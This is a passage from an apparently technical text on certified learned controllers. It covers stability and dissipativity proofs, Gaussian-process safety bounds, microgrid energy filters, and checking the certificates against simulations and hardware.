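| Neural controller with Lyapunov function | 119.7 | 125.7 | 3,191 | Yes |
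| Dissipativity, cost not shaped | 75.2 | 42.5 | 413 | Yes |
| Dissipativity, cost shaped | 37.8 | 15.1 | 361 | Yes |
| Direct minimisation of the cost | 38.8 | 13.7 | 284 | No |

On the first task, the certified controller did slightly better than the one without a proof, but on the rod its cost was 27% higher. On a linear circuit, its cost matched the known optimum of 19.5. Direct minimisation gave 15.0, but only because the cost was measured over runs of limited length, and the resulting controller did not stabilise the circuit.

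The certified region for the rod is small, since each state must be within 0.1 of its target. The proof guarantees stability but does not bound the L2 gain. It provides some robustness, because the same controller stabilises every plant that satisfies the same inequality. With the numbers above, the proof covers x' = ax + u for every a up to 1, although u = −3x stabilises the plant for every a below 3.

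### When the model is learned from data

So far the design model has come from equations, but in a second experiment in the 2022 paper, Junnarkar and colleagues fitted a neural network with two tanh units to simulated pendulum data and certified a controller for that network. The proof is still valid, but it applies only to the network, not to the simulated pendulum.

They then ran the controller on the original pendulum equations from 49 starting states, on a grid of angles up to 180 degrees from upright and angular speeds up to 8 rad/s. All 49 runs converged, which is encouraging, but adjacent starting angles are 60 degrees apart, so the test could miss failures between them. If the starts had been random, 49 successes would still be compatible with failure from about 6% of the range.

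A fit that is accurate on average cannot replace a proof either. The network's mean squared error was about 10⁻⁷ per time step, but an error of 0.01 in one state out of a thousand, and none in the rest, would give the same average. A certificate requires a bound on the largest error, which a designer could then include in an uncertain block.

Gaussian processes can provide such a bound. A Gaussian process predicts the plant's response at each state and input, with a standard deviation that is small near the recorded data and large far from it. Felix Berkenkamp and colleagues used this in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (2017), assuming that, with a chosen probability, the true response is within a certain number of standard deviations of the prediction at every state and input simultaneously.

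Their algorithm begins with a controller that is safe in some small region. It searches for the largest region in which a Lyapunov function, the counterpart of V for stability, decreases under every plant response within the error bounds. It checks this on a grid of states, and a limit on how quickly the functions can change extends the check to the states between grid points. It then gathers data where the model's predictions are least certain, but only where it can show that the plant will stay in the region. New data narrow the error bounds, which can enlarge the region and allow a better controller. They demonstrated the method on a simulated pendulum.

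In the one-state example, suppose that, given the data, the coefficient of x has a 95% probability of being between 0.5 and 1.5. A gain of at most 0.5 then requires k ≥ 3.5, at a control cost of 2.45. If more data narrow the range to between 0.9 and 1.1, k = 3.1 is enough and the control cost falls to 2.29.

The 95% is the probability that the interval contains the true coefficient, not the share of disturbances the controller resists. The bound holds for every disturbance if the interval contains that coefficient; otherwise it may fail, and running the same controller again will not help. The 95% depends on assumptions about the noise and about how smooth the plant's response is. Dry friction, which changes abruptly when a part starts to move, can violate the smoothness assumption, and the 95% then no longer applies.

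### Microgrids, heating systems and hardware

Some studies apply these ideas to models of real equipment. *Reinforcement Learning Based Distributed Control of Dissipative Networked Systems* (Kosaraju, Sivaranjani and colleagues, 2021) simulates a direct-current microgrid of four generating units in a ring, each of which learns its own voltage controller. Without a controller, the units and the lines between them are dissipative, and the sum of their storage functions is a storage function for the whole grid, much as in the monotone power-network controllers. A learned controller can make the grid lose this dissipativity by feeding in energy at the wrong moments.

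A filter at each unit prevents this by keeping a running balance, which in the simplest version is the energy the controller has absorbed so far minus the energy it has supplied. At each step the controller may supply at most a fixed fraction η of the balance. With a balance of 10 and η = 0.2, it may supply 2. If the learned action would supply more, the filter makes the smallest correction that respects the limit. This is more flexible than the gain filter described earlier, which does not track how much energy the loop has dissipated. The grid is stable even if the units use different learning algorithms, and each unit needs at most the outputs of its neighbours.

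The guarantee assumes that a permitted action always exists, but each converter accepts only commands between 0 and 1, so there may not be one. The simulation also uses Euler's method, which can add energy that the plant's resistance then has to absorb. For an undamped oscillator with frequency 1, each step of length h multiplies the energy by 1 + h². Kosaraju and colleagues started the grid near its target voltages and raised every load by 5%. The voltages returned to their targets and the balances stayed positive, but this was a mild test, run only in simulation.

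Kretchmar, working with Charles Anderson, Peter Young and Douglas Hittle at Colorado State University, turned to industrial processes in 2000. In one case study, he compares a decoupling controller with a robust one and a learning one on a distillation column with uncertain actuator gains. A decoupling controller inverts the model so that each command changes only one output.

A small model error can do a lot of damage in columns of this kind. Suppose that, in a well-known model Sigurd Skogestad, Manfred Morari and John Doyle published in 1988, one actuator delivers 20% too much and the other 20% too little. Without feedback, a decoupling command meant to change the first output by 1 and leave the second unchanged would change them by 14.8 and 17.3. A 20% error in the one-state actuator would only raise the gain from 0.5 to 0.71. Kretchmar also shows a neural controller that is unstable on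 the perturbed column.

Another of his case studies, on a heating, ventilation and air-conditioning system, includes a hardware laboratory as well as mathematical models. The hardware matters because only measurements can show whether real valves, pipes and sensors behave as the design model allows.

Junnarkar and colleagues tested their certified controllers only in simulation. The quadcopter and the cart-pole described earlier were real machines, but their controllers had no proven bound on the L2 gain.

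An engineer can test a certificate on hardware by checking whether the plant stays within the uncertainty allowed by the design model. In the earlier one-state model x' = x + w + u + d, w is the output of an uncertain block with input x and a gain of at most 0.5. In a laboratory without disturbances, the engineer can record x and u from rest, calculate w = x' − x − u, and check whether ‖w‖ is at most half of ‖x‖. If the true coefficient of x is 1.6, then w = 0.6x, and one recording is enough to show that the certificate does not apply to this plant. If the coefficient is 1.4, the recording agrees with the model, but the plant may still behave differently at other speeds, temperatures or loads.
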